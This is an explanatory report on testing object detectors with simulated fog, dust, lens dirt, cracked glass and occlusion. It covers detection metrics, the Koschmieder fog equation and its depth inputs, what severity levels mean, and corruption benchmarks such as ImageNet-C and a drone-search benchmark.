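# Simulated fog, dust and occlusion as tests of object-detection models

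## Object detection, recall and degraded views

Object detection is the computer-vision task of finding objects in an image and stating what and where each one is. A detector takes in a photograph or video frame and returns a list of rectangular boxes, each with a class such as "person" or "truck". It does not identify individuals. Padilla, Passos and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Comparative Analysis of Object Detection Metrics with a Companion Open-Source Toolkit* that a pedestrian detector looks for any pedestrian. Working out who the pedestrian is would be a separate task. Cars use detectors to notice people in the road, and rescue teams run them on drone footage to search for missing people.

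Detectors miss more objects in fog, dust or darkness, or when something blocks the view. Real bad weather is unpredictable, and labelling pictures of it is slow. Evaluators therefore often add artificial fog or dirt to clear images, at a strength they choose, and count how many objects the detector still finds.

### Boxes, scores and matches

Each box has a class and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, defined this score as the probability that the box contains an object, multiplied by how closely the box fits that object. Other detectors compute the score differently but use it in much the same way. The model generates many candidate boxes, most of them useless, and discards those that score below a confidence threshold. Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection*, found that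 a poorly chosen threshold causes many false alarms or misses.

An evaluator grades the model's output by comparing its boxes with the ground truth, the boxes that human annotators have drawn around the objects in the image. The two sets almost never match exactly, so the evaluator needs a rule for what counts as close enough. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together.

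Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 square pixels and together cover 5,000, which gives an IoU of 0.6, a match under the common cut-off of 0.5. If the detector's box is 20 pixels off, the IoU falls to 0.33, and the evaluator records both a missed pedestrian and a false alarm, although the detector clearly responded to someone. The same shift lowers the IoU more when the box is small, so for a distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide, a 10-pixel shift is enough to bring it down to 0.33. Distant pedestrians are also the ones fog hides first, so a fog test can confuse failing to find a person with drawing the box slightly off.

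The evaluator must also avoid crediting a model twice for detecting the same object. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), which tests person detectors for drone searches, goes through the detections from the highest score to the lowest and lets each true box match only one of them. A second box on the same person then counts as a false alarm. This rule may be too strict for driving. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) argues that duplicate boxes on a real pedestrian do less harm than false detections scattered around the scene.

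### Recall, precision and the relative drop

Matching gives three counts: correct detections (true positives, TP), false alarms (false positives, FP) and missed objects (false negatives, FN). These counts are used to calculate two ratios.

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall is the share of the objects really present that the detector finds. Precision is the share of its reported boxes that are correct.

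If a detector finds 90 of the 100 pedestrians in a set of clear-air images, its recall is 0.90. If it finds 60 when fog is added to the same images, its recall is 0.60. The relative recall drop is the loss divided by the clear-air recall, which here is (0.90 − 0.60) / 0.90, or one third. Vinaykumar and Kamasani report losses in this relative form because their two image collections differ in difficulty even in good weather. Some papers give the complement instead. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, report the share of performance a model keeps, so a higher figure is better.

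The relative drop in recall can mislead if it is reported without the recall in clear conditions. A detector that goes from 0.90 to 0.60 in fog and one that goes from 0.60 to 0.40 have both lost one third of their recall, but in fog the first misses 40 of 100 pedestrians and the second misses 60. The relative drop also doesn't show that the first detector's misses have quadrupled, from 10 to 40.

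Precision can rise even as recall falls. Suppose the detector reported 100 boxes in clear air, 90 of them correct, and 64 in fog, 60 of them correct. Its precision would rise from 0.90 to 0.94, but it would miss 30 more people. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues, 2026) found that fog reduced recall far more than precision when detectors trained on clear images were used to detect small drones in the sky.

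Both ratios depend on the confidence threshold. Lowering it admits more boxes, which tends to raise recall and lower precision. Confidence scores are not comparable between models. Vinaykumar and Kamasani chose the threshold that best balanced precision and recall on clear images, and got 0.99, 0.65 and 0.45 for three detectors on the same collection. They kept the same thresholds for the degraded images. A search crew must choose a threshold before take-off, so a test that retuned it for each kind of weather would measure a best case that crews don't get in the field.

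Mean average precision, or mAP, does not depend on a single score threshold. The evaluator ranks all detections of one class by score and plots precision against recall at each step down the list. The area under that curve is the average precision for the class, and the mean over all classes is mAP. Conventions vary. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) describes the procedure for COCO, a widely used collection of labelled photographs with 80 categories. That procedure samples the curve at 101 recall levels and repeats the calculation for IoU cut-offs from 0.50 to 0.95. In the usual shorthand, given in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), mAP@50 uses only the lenient 0.50 cut-off and mAP@50:95 is the average over all the cut-offs.

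Recall at the frozen threshold and mAP are most useful together. If recall collapses in fog while mAP holds up, the detector still responds to the people but gives them lower scores, and a lower threshold would recover many of them. If both collapse, changing the threshold will not help much. On its own, mAP is a poor guide to safety. *ROD-Dataset* (2026), a benchmark of street obstacles for a device that warns pedestrians, argues that mAP averaged over strict overlap cut-offs penalises a roughly placed box, even though such a box is good enough for an alert. Recall totalled over all classes can also hide failures on individual classes. People and cars make up 36.2 percent of the objects in that benchmark's test images, so a model could miss every fire hydrant and still have high overall recall.

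### What a miss costs

The warning device shows why recall comes first in this field. A false alarm gives its user, who may be visually impaired, a needless vibration, but a miss means the user walks into an obstacle. Vinaykumar and Kamasani stress that in a drone search, misses also give no sign that anything is wrong. An operator can see that a box is crooked, but a frame with no boxes looks the same whether the hillside is empty or the detector has stopped detecting people.

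*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) evaluates a street scene in which the detector found five of nine objects. All five detections were correct, so precision was 100 percent, but recall was about 56 percent. One of the four missed objects was a cyclist, and hitting the cyclist would probably have been fatal. The paper's own metric, which accounts for the severity of a possible collision, gave the scene a score of zero.

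Ordinary recall would have counted that cyclist the same as any other missed object. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* argues that a pedestrian directly in front of the car should matter more than one in a distant crowd. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) uses a similar idea to define a safety-weighted recall, in which dangerous objects count for more. In the worked example, if the 30 pedestrians lost in fog were all 150 metres away, the car may have time to find them later. If they were 20 metres away, it probably does not, but plain recall is the same in both cases.

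Precision still matters. A detector can raise its recall by setting its threshold near zero and marking much of the scene as objects, but a car that brakes for people who are not there creates other dangers. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), which trained detectors to avoid missing pedestrians close to the car, describes false positives as a serious safety concern that it had yet to address. Some degradations also produce many false alarms. Under simulated sun glare on water, one of Vinaykumar and Kamasani's detectors went from 33 false alarms to 655, an increase that recall alone would not show.

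### Three families of detector

Most tests of degraded images compare detectors from a few design families. Two-stage detectors first propose regions that might hold an object, then classify each region and refine its box. The standard example, Faster R-CNN (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), combines a proposal network and a detection network that share most of their computation. Single-stage detectors skip the proposals. The original YOLO, from Redmon and colleagues, divides the image into a grid and predicts boxes and classes for every cell in one pass, which made it fast enough for live video. Detectors of both kinds have traditionally needed non-maximum suppression, a clean-up step that deletes overlapping boxes on the same object. A third family uses transformers, networks that relate every part of their input to every other part. It began with DETR, introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection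 with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020), which outputs the whole set of boxes at once and needs no clean-up step. DETR was weaker than Faster R-CNN on small objects, and it and its early successors were too slow for live use. Zhao and colleagues addressed the speed problem with RT-DETR. Some newer designs combine features of these families. For example, *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a YOLO model that also works without non-maximum suppression.

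### Four ways to lose sight of something

Particles of fog, smoke or dust between the camera and an object block part of the object's light and scatter other light into the lens. This reduces the scene's contrast, and the loss increases with distance. A pedestrian at 10 metres may stay clearly visible while another at 80 metres fades from view.

Scene occlusion means that one object hides part of another, as when a parked van hides all of a child except the head. The visible part is as sharp as before. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) discusses an earlier study of why detectors miss objects and finds it mostly inconclusive, except that detectors miss large objects and slightly occluded objects less often.

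Lens obstruction is dirt, water or damage on the camera lens or on the window in front of it. A patch of mud on the lens stays in the same part of the frame and hides anything that passes behind it, at any distance. This report uses separate terms because "occlusion" alone could mean either a van blocking the view or mud on the lens.

Poor light weakens the signal across the whole image, so random noise becomes larger relative to it.

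Distinguishing the causes of a degraded view is useful because the remedies differ. A wiper may clear the glass but does nothing about fog. Vinaykumar and Kamasani suggest a thermal camera for night searches because it needs no daylight, but it cannot show what is behind a van. Real conditions often combine several causes, such as darkness, rain and glare during a flood at night. Vinaykumar and Kamasani list as a limitation that they apply only one degradation at a time.

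### Why simulate

If a detector's recall at a junction is lower on a foggy day than on a clear one, the fog may be the reason, but the pedestrians are also different people in different places, and more of them may have been walking behind parked cars. Vinaykumar and Kamasani faced this problem when they tested one of their detectors on real night photographs from another collection. It did very badly, but the photographs showed lit city streets and people at a different scale from those in its training data. Without daytime versions of the same scenes, they could not tell how much of the failure was due to the dark.

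Simulation can produce a degraded copy of a clear image, so a detector can be tested on both views of the same scene. Pouladi and colleagues, who cite the difficulty of collecting and annotating real foggy footage, made five foggy versions of each clear test image, from light to severe. Adding fog to a photograph does not move anyone in it, so boxes drawn on the clear image are still correct on the foggy one, and nobody has to guess where the people are. Of the effects Vinaykumar and Kamasani simulate, only a ripple for flood water shifts parts of the image, by at most about 1.4 pixels in a frame 4,000 pixels wide. Their software regenerates exactly the same degraded images on any machine, so others can repeat the test on a new detector.

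Because the labels are unchanged, a person whom the simulated fog or darkness has completely erased still counts as a miss when recall is calculated. Vinaykumar and Kamasani raise this problem for their darkest images and conclude that part of the loss may lie with the camera. The person in the road goes undetected either way, but the cause matters to an engineer who has to choose between retraining the detector and buying another sensor.

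Degraded photographs are the simplest form of evidence. In a severity search, testers look for the weakest fog or smallest obstruction that changes a detector's output. In scenes rendered by a graphics engine, they can also move a pedestrian or replace a van. Physical chambers expose a real camera to real fog or dust under controlled conditions. Testers lose most of that control when they record in natural weather. They have no control over the conditions in crash records, and no clear-air version of the same drive for comparison.

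## How fog, dust and obstructions are simulated

Most programs that add fog to a photograph use the same equation, usually named after the meteorologist Harald Koschmieder. It calculates the light that fog removes and the light it scatters into the lens. With some changes, the equation also works for smoke, airborne dust and murky water. Simulating mud on a lens or a van in front of a pedestrian requires a different method.

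### The fog equation

A ray of light crossing fog may pass straight through, or a droplet may absorb it or send it in a new direction. Following every droplet would take far too long, so von Bernuth, Volk and Bringmann, in *Simulating Photo-realistic Snow and Fog on Existing Images*, assume that a ray meets the same number of droplets in each metre it travels. Each thin slice of fog then removes the same fraction of the light that reaches it. If β is the rate of loss per metre, the fraction of light still on course after d metres is

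t = exp(−βd)

This fraction is the transmission. The droplets in each slice also redirect some daylight towards the camera, and the fog in front of the slice removes part of that light in turn. A slice at distance x therefore contributes βA exp(−βx) per metre of thickness. Adding up all the slices from 0 to d gives A(1 − t), and the full equation is

I = J t + A(1 − t)

J is the brightness of a point in the clear image and I is its brightness in fog. A is the airlight, the brightness of fog so thick that nothing shows through it. The value of t falls from 1 right in front of the camera, where the fog changes nothing, towards 0 far away, where every object takes on the colour of the airlight. The program does this calculation for every pixel, and separately for red, green and blue in a colour image.

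Testers usually specify fog by its visibility V, the distance at which contrast has fallen to 5 percent, because an attenuation coefficient such as β = 0.06 is hard to picture. Two surfaces at the same distance d receive the same airlight, so the difference in their brightness is multiplied by the transmission, t = exp(−βd). Setting exp(−βV) equal to 0.05 gives β = ln 20 / V, or roughly 3 / V. The 5 percent threshold is a convention based on the faintest contrast a human observer can make out. A detector may fail at a much shorter distance or, in principle, a longer one.

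In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, β is ln 20 / 50, or about 0.06 per metre. Transmission is 0.55 at 10 metres, 0.22 at 25 metres and 0.05 at 50 metres. Suppose a pedestrian in dark clothes has a brightness of 0.2, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, and stands against a wall with a brightness of 0.6. Both are 25 metres away and the airlight is 0.8. In the fog, the pedestrian's brightness becomes 0.2 × 0.22 + 0.8 × 0.78, or 0.67, and the wall's becomes 0.76. The contrast between them falls from 0.4 to about 0.09. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels of each colour, so the difference falls from 102 levels to 23, and it would be 5 if both were 50 metres away.

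The equation applies to amounts of light, but cameras brighten the dark tones when they save a picture, so a pixel value of 0.5 stands for only about a fifth of the light of a white pixel. *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025) notes that almost all work on measuring or removing fog applies the equation to pixel values anyway, and fog simulators commonly do the same. If one instead converts the pedestrian and the wall to amounts of light (using the typical power of 2.2), adds the fog and converts back, the remaining contrast at 25 metres is about 0.04, half the earlier figure. Two programs that simulate "50-metre fog" can therefore give the detector quite different images.

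### Where the distances come from

The equation needs a distance for every pixel, which an ordinary photograph does not record. Two cameras side by side can provide these distances. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) explains that a point in the scene appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the left and right images, and that the shift is larger for nearer points. Distance is the focal length times the gap between the cameras, divided by the shift. KITTI and Cityscapes, two large collections of labelled street images, include such pairs. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, is another source, but its range is limited. A program that filled the gaps in lidar data produced poor distances beyond that range, especially in the sky, so *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) estimates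 distance from the photograph alone.

A neural network makes that estimate using cues, such as perspective and the usual size of a car, that it learned from pictures with known distances. Some of these networks output distances in metres, while others give only relative depth, which shows that a truck is farther away than a cyclist but not by how much. Pouladi and colleagues used MiDaS, which gives relative depth. They rescaled its output to a fixed range, then smoothed it so that jumps in depth lined up with the edges of objects.

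When depth is relative, β is no longer a loss per metre. Foggy Cityscapes, which has distances in metres, uses values from 0.005 to 0.02, which correspond to visibilities of 600 to 150 metres. *Language Prompt vs. Image Enhancement* (2026) draws β at random from the whole numbers 1 to 5. The two ranges can't be compared directly because the distances are on different scales. If depth runs from 0 to 1, a β of 3 leaves the farthest point with 5 percent of its light, whether that point is 60 metres or 6 kilometres away.

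Errors in depth make the simulated fog too thin or too thick. In the 50-metre fog above, if a network places the pedestrian at 20 metres instead of 25, the pedestrian is left with about a third too much contrast. Local errors are easier to notice; the von Bernuth team found that even tiny flaws in a depth map produced visible bright or dark spots, and concluded that simulated fog would stay inconsistent until depth maps improved.

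Some programs assign distances from a pixel's position in the image instead of measuring or estimating them from the scene. *Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception* (2025) assigns 160 metres to the top row and reduces the distance steadily to zero at the bottom. This is tolerable on an open road, but the roof of a lorry just ahead gets thicker fog than its wheels. *PIEDet* (2026) uses a formula that puts the greatest distance at the centre of the picture. With its β of 0.1, transmission in a picture of 500 by 375 pixels is about 0.11 at the centre and 0.37 in the corners. A person in the middle of the frame therefore gets the thickest fog even when standing next to the camera. *Language Prompt vs. Image Enhancement* criticises a similar collection, VOC Fog, as unrealistic because it departs from the scattering model.

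The simulation also needs a value for the airlight. *PIEDet* uses a mid-grey of 0.5, while *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* gives pure white as a common choice. *Language Prompt vs. Image Enhancement* estimates a separate value from each photograph because a single constant would make all the fog look alike.

### From droplets to dust

A more detailed simulation calculates β from the particles themselves. Venkatachalam, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection*, draw droplet sizes from a statistical distribution. They use Mie theory, which describes how small spheres scatter and absorb light, to find how much light of each wavelength a droplet removes. Multiplying this by the number of droplets per unit volume of air gives β. The von Bernuth team did this separately for red, green and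 blue. β usually differs only slightly between these colours because fog droplets are many times larger than the wavelengths of visible light, which is why fog looks white or grey.

Airborne dust is often yellow or brown, partly because many minerals absorb blue light. The standard collections of simulated corruptions had no sand dust when Hasegawa and Katano (2026), in *PERSTAT*, wanted to test software that cleans up images from vehicle cameras. They wrote their own version of the fog equation, with a separate transmission for each colour c:

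I_c = J_c t_c + A_c(1 − t_c), where t_c = exp(−β k_c D)

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlight, A | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Relative attenuation, k | 0.55 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

β was chosen so that the average transmission of blue light was 0.75, 0.45 and 0.20 at severity levels 1, 3 and 5. Where blue transmission is 0.20, green is 0.30 and red is 0.41. A grey pixel of 0.5 in all three colours becomes 0.68 red, 0.63 green and 0.48 blue, a pale sandy yellow. About twice as much red contrast as blue remains, so pedestrians in red and blue jackets fade differently.

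This model differs most from the fog equation in D, which is a density rather than a distance. Hasegawa and Katano set D to 0.5 + 0.5P, where P is a random fractal pattern resembling cloud. If P runs from 0 to 1, the thickest patches are twice as dense as the thinnest. The patches look plausible, but a pedestrian at 5 metres and a lorry at 80 metres behind the same patch lose the same share of their light. The pattern also stays fixed to the frame throughout a video clip, so the dust moves with the camera.

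Real dust often forms a cloud of limited size, for example behind a lorry on a dirt road. Hadj-Bachir, de Souza and colleagues (2021) simulated such clouds for lidar in *Modelling of LIDAR sensor disturbances by solid airborne particles*. Their program lets a tester set the size and density of the particles and the shape of the cloud. For a camera, the distance in the equation would be the length of the light's path inside the cloud. In their garage experiment, a cloud six metres from the sensor stood in front of a car at 16 metres and a truck at 40 metres. In a camera image, such a cloud would weaken the light from both by about the same fraction, whereas uniform fog would hide the truck first. The simulated particles are identical spheres, and the model does not yet cover mixed materials, irregular grains, changes over time or dust thrown up by tyres.

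A smooth veil also leaves out single grains close to the lens, which appear as blurred blobs or streaks. Snow and rain present the same problem, and the fog equation does not hold for them, according to *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images*. To simulate snow, the von Bernuth team rebuilt each photograph as a three-dimensional scene, filled a box in front of the camera with separate flakes, and treated the snow farther away as a veil. To blur the moving flakes, they rendered about 30 moments within one exposure and averaged them. The method could be adapted to dust.

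### Dirt and cracks on the glass

Simulating dirt on a lens requires no distance data, because the dirt covers the same part of the frame whatever is behind it. In *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation*, Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues (2025) simulated dust on the camera of a spacecraft landing on a comet, where the thrusters blow grains onto the lens. Each grain is a dark spot with a Gaussian profile, darkest at the centre and fading smoothly outwards. The program places 30 to 100 grains of random width and darkness on an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and subtracts their darkness from the image's brightness.

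The number of grains was chosen by eye to darken the image noticeably, without measuring a real lens. The grains are also small. Even 100 of the largest would darken only a few percent of the frame, so most objects in a street scene would have no grain in front of them. A tester who used this model for a pedestrian detector would need to record which people were behind a grain, since an average over everyone would mostly reflect the people who were not.

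Cracked glass has a more complicated shape. In *Fractured Glass, Failing Cameras*, Prabhakar, Girnar and Kusari collected only 65 pictures of real broken glass online, so they simulated more. Their program scatters points over a flat sheet and joins them into triangles. It then applies a force at one point and passes the stress outwards along the triangles' edges. The glass cracks where the stress exceeds its strength. Passing stress along every edge made cracks run backwards, so the program follows only the most heavily stressed edges. It then links the stressed points with a network of lines without loops.

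The next step calculates how much light each crack reflects and draws the cracks over an existing photograph. A camera focused on the road cannot also focus on glass directly in front of it, so the program blurs the cracks. It can also keep the cracks sharp and blur the road. One pattern takes about 1.6 seconds, compared with about 20 hours for an earlier simulator of breaking sheets. The rendering step does not trace how broken glass bends light from the road, so the program uses the blur in place of that distortion.

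### Hiding one object behind another

The easiest way to simulate occlusion is to paste something over part of an object, either a plain rectangle or a cut-out picture of a car. Testers usually measure severity as the fraction of the object's unobstructed area that is hidden. In a rendered scene, the software can draw a pedestrian alone, draw the same view again with a van in place, and count the pedestrian's missing pixels. In a photograph, the tester needs the pedestrian's outline. If only a bounding box is available, the fraction is approximate, because part of every box is background.

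Two obstructions can hide the same fraction of a person but leave very different parts visible. A wall may hide the legs, while a sign of the same area may hide the head and chest. Pasting an object into the image as an obstruction can introduce hard edges, wrong shadows or a car too large for its position. A grey rectangle avoids some of these faults but doesn't look like anything found in a street. The tester also has to label a pasted car, or the evaluator will count a correct detection of it as a false alarm.

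Occlusion also makes it harder to match predicted boxes to true ones. Suppose a pedestrian's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and a parked car hides the lower 60 rows. If the detector draws a perfect box around the visible part but the true box covers the whole body, their IoU is 0.4. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the detection counts as a miss, even though the detector found all of the visible part. Testers therefore need to state whether the true boxes cover whole objects or only the visible parts.

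### Filters, rendering and generative editing

To add fog with an image filter, the tester starts with a clear, labelled photograph, obtains a distance for each pixel, chooses the visibility and airlight, and computes the new pixel values. The tester can vary the visibility without changing anything else in the image. The simplest filters don't use distances. For example, the fog in ImageNet-C, a widely used set of corruptions, is a random cloudy pattern laid over the whole picture, so near and far objects fade alike.

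A less obvious weakness of filters is that they alter the image after the camera has recorded it. In real fog, a camera records faint contrast and then adds its own electronic noise. A filter instead reduces the contrast of a clear photograph and the noise already in it by the same factor. The pedestrian at 25 metres becomes fainter but no noisier relative to the background, so apart from rounding, a detector could recover the original by stretching the contrast. In real fog, stretching the contrast would amplify the noise as well. Filters also leave out the camera's automatic exposure and the glow that fog produces around headlights.

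Physics-based rendering starts from a three-dimensional scene. *Towards Scaling Marine Perception with Synthetic Data* (2026) applies it to underwater images. The program places objects at random on scanned terrain, and a physics engine works out how they come to rest. A renderer then produces the view as it would look in air, along with an exact depth image and the labels. Finally, the program applies a version of the fog equation in which each colour has one coefficient for the light lost and another for the light scattered back. This method is fast enough for live simulation, but its attenuation is slightly less realistic than that of volumetric rendering, which calculates the light within the water.

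Programs that trace many rays per pixel through the fog are among the slowest. *UniSER* (2025) takes an intermediate approach, adding one term to the equation for the balance between scattering and absorption and another for light that scatters more than once. To simplify the calculation, it assumes that particles scatter light equally in all directions, although fog droplets scatter most of it forward. Rendering gives testers exact distances and lets them move a pedestrian five metres back and repeat the test. However, the people, cars and road surfaces are all artificial, and a detector trained on photographs may do badly on them even in clear air, so a fair test compares the foggy rendering with a clear rendering of the same scene.

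Generative editing uses a neural network that has learned what a condition looks like from example pictures. *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (2026) simulates fog with the fog equation but uses a network, CycleGAN-Turbo, to turn day into night. Night has no comparably short formula. Darkening every pixel would not change the direction of the shadows or turn on the lamps, but a network trained on night pictures can imitate such effects. The program resizes each photograph to the size the network accepts, converts it to night and restores the original size.

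The translated image looks convincingly like night, but the tester has little control over how dark it is. An editing program that accepts a written request for "dense fog" has the same limitation, since "dense" doesn't specify a visibility in metres. The network may also erase a distant worker or alter one beyond recognition, and the original label would then mark something that is no longer there. If the photograph is larger than the network's input, resizing also removes detail from small figures before any darkness is added. Running the detector on daytime images that have been resized but not translated would show how much of the drop in detection comes from resizing.

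### What a severity level means

Testers often report severity as a word or a level from 1 to 5. The table converts several fog settings to visibility and to transmission at 25 metres.

| Fog setting | Visibility | Transmission at 25 m |
|---|---|---|
| "Heavy" in *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* | 300–500 m | 0.78–0.86 |
| Strongest in Foggy Cityscapes, from Pouladi and colleagues | 150 m | 0.61 |
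| "100 m" in *Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception* | 80 m | 0.39 |
| "Dense" in Venkatachalam and colleagues | 30 m | 0.08 |

About four fifths of the light from a person 25 metres away reaches the camera through "heavy" fog in one collection, compared with less than a tenth through "dense" fog in another. The third row contains an error. The paper gives β as 0.0375 for a visibility of 100 metres, but ln 20 / 100 is 0.030, and a β of 0.0375 corresponds to a visibility of 80 metres.

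Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, sort corruptions by where they arise and how they look. Corruptions can arise in the environment, the lens and sensor, the image-processing software, or data transfer. Separating origin from appearance is useful because corruptions that look alike can have different causes. An out-of-focus lens, a moving camera and smoothing software all produce blur, but a detector that works on one kind of blur may fail on another.

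They also applied 59 corruptions from three existing sets to 5,000 COCO photographs and measured how much each level of corruption changed the images. One measure was the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. A lower figure means a larger change, and a fall of 10 decibels means the average squared difference between pixels has grown tenfold. At level 1, "Gaussian Blur" gave 27.5 decibels in ImageNet-C but made no measurable change in a set designed for studies of image quality. By level 5, the two versions were within a decibel of each other. "Fog" at level 3 gave 12.3 decibels in ImageNet-C and 10.1 in a set of simulated camera failures.

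Higher severity levels do not always have stronger effects. "Lens Obstruction" changed the images by almost the same amount at levels 3, 4 and 5. "Color Block" did not measurably change the images at any level, so passing its level 5 would not show that a detector is robust. The measures can also disagree. In the camera-failure set, fog at level 5 was closer to the clear image than fog at level 3 by PSNR, but farther from it by LPIPS, which uses a neural network to approximate how different two pictures look to people. Becker and colleagues stress that these figures describe how much the image changes and do not predict how hard detection becomes. Some benchmarks, including AegisBench, calibrate their severity levels.

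Visibility in metres is a better label for fog than a severity level, and Venkatachalam and colleagues chose it partly because it helps show where perception starts to degrade. But it doesn't measure how much the fog obscures a particular object. In fog with 50-metre visibility, 74 percent of the light from a person 5 metres away reaches the camera, compared with 5 percent from a person 50 metres away, so recall depends heavily on where people happen to stand. Recording each object's transmission, the fraction of its light that reaches the camera, solves only part of this problem, because distance also changes the object's size in the image. A person at 25 metres in 50-metre fog and a person at 50 metres in 100-metre fog both have a transmission of 0.22, but the second covers only a quarter as many pixels.

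## Tests that degrade real photographs at fixed severity levels

Testers who add fog or dust to photographs usually choose a few severity levels in advance, make a degraded copy of every test image at each level, and run the detector on all the copies. Every detector receives the same images, so researchers can compare a new model's results with those from years earlier. The design comes from image classification, in which a model names the main object in a picture but does not locate it.

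### From ImageNet-C to street scenes

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Three corruptions are types of noise, four are types of blur, four are classed as weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and the rest are digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each has five severity levels, which makes 75 degraded versions of the collection. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on these corruptions because they wanted to test how models perform on degradations absent from their training data.

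Some corruptions are harder than others. To put them on a common footing, Hendrycks and Dietterich divided a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network. If E(c,s) is the share of images that the model misclassifies under corruption c at level s, the corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(c,1) + … + E(c,5)] / [the same sum for AlexNet]

The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 77 percent, meaning it made about a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images. On clear images, its error rate was 23.9 percent, compared with 43.5 percent for AlexNet. Once Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each model's clear-image errors, they found almost no gain in robustness, so ResNet-50 did better on corrupted images mostly because it was a better classifier overall.

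Michaelis and colleagues applied the same 15 corruptions at the same five levels to object detection later in 2019. They used photographs from Pascal VOC and COCO, two general collections, and street scenes from Cityscapes. Their two summary measures are the mean performance under corruption (mPC) and the relative performance under corruption (rPC):

mPC = (1/15) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s P(c,s)

rPC = mPC / P(clear)

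On degraded photographs, Faster R-CNN kept 60 percent of its clear-image average precision on Pascal VOC, 50 percent on COCO and 33 percent on Cityscapes, which has many small objects. The Pascal figure uses only the lenient IoU cut-off of 0.5, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other two.

Enlarging the backbone, the part of the network that turns an image into features, raised Faster R-CNN's score on clear COCO images from 36.3 to 41.3 and on corrupted ones from 18.2 to 23.4. Both versions lost about 18 points to corruption, but the larger one started higher, so its rPC was 57 percent rather than 50. Cascade R-CNN, which has a more elaborate final stage, gained 4.1 points on clear images but only 1.9 on corrupted ones. Michaelis and colleagues concluded that the later stages of a detector can't make up for what the backbone fails to extract.

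The amount of pixel change poorly predicted how much detection performance fell. Impulse noise greatly reduces performance although it alters only a few pixels, while fog and brightness changes alter nearly every pixel but leave local structure intact. On Pascal VOC, Faster R-CNN tended to keep more of its performance under corruptions that changed the pixels more, with a correlation of 0.45.

On Foggy Cityscapes, Faster R-CNN kept 83, 69 and 51 percent of its average precision at visibilities of 600, 300 and 150 metres. Adding copies of the training images repainted in the textures of random paintings raised the 150-metre figure to 72 percent, although no training image contained simulated fog. On real driving footage, a detector trained on daytime images kept 72 percent of its performance at night. One trained in clear weather kept 99 percent on images labelled "rainy", but many of those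 showed only wet roads.

*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that four newer detectors, YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR, also lost mAP steadily as the corruption of COCO images became more severe.

### What an average hides

mPC weights every corruption equally, so fog counts as much as JPEG compression. A detector that found nothing in fog at any severity level, but performed as well under the other 14 corruptions as on clean images, would still have an rPC of 93 percent. That score would be of little use to a harbour that needed cameras for foggy mornings.

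Another weakness of averaging over levels is that the score depends on how strong the benchmark's designers made each one. Milder levels would have given every detector a better score. A higher level also does not always change the image more. Becker and colleagues found that the elastic transform, an ImageNet-C corruption that stretches and squeezes small regions, changed COCO photographs much less at level 3 than at level 2. The transform also shifts objects without moving their ground-truth boxes, so part of the drop in score comes from labels that no longer fit.

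Results also depend on the choice of corruption set. Becker and colleagues ran YOLOv10 on all three of their sets and found that ImageNet-C corruptions generally did more damage than distortions from image-quality research at the same nominal level. Simulated camera failures sometimes caused abrupt drops in performance that the other sets did not. Robustness scores from different sets therefore can't be compared, even if both average over five severity levels.

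### AegisBench and its nine conditions

AegisBench, the drone-search benchmark by Vinaykumar and Kamasani, reports each condition separately. Its nine corruptions fall into four disaster families: flood (sun glare, muddy water and standing flood water); wildfire (smoke and a warm haze lit by fire); storm (rain, motion blur and low light); and earthquake aftermath (dust). Each corruption has three severities, which makes 28 conditions including the clear images. Testing three detectors on two image collections under each condition gives 168 combinations.

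HERIDAL consists of wilderness photographs taken from high altitude. Each measures 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, and the 101 test images contain 337 people. SARD consists of frames from lower-altitude video of actors playing lost or injured people. Its 862 test images measure 640 by 640 pixels and contain 1,097 people. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so Vinaykumar and Kamasani kept related frames together when they divided SARD into training and test images. They cut each HERIDAL photograph into 20 overlapping tiles, ran the detector on every tile and merged the boxes.

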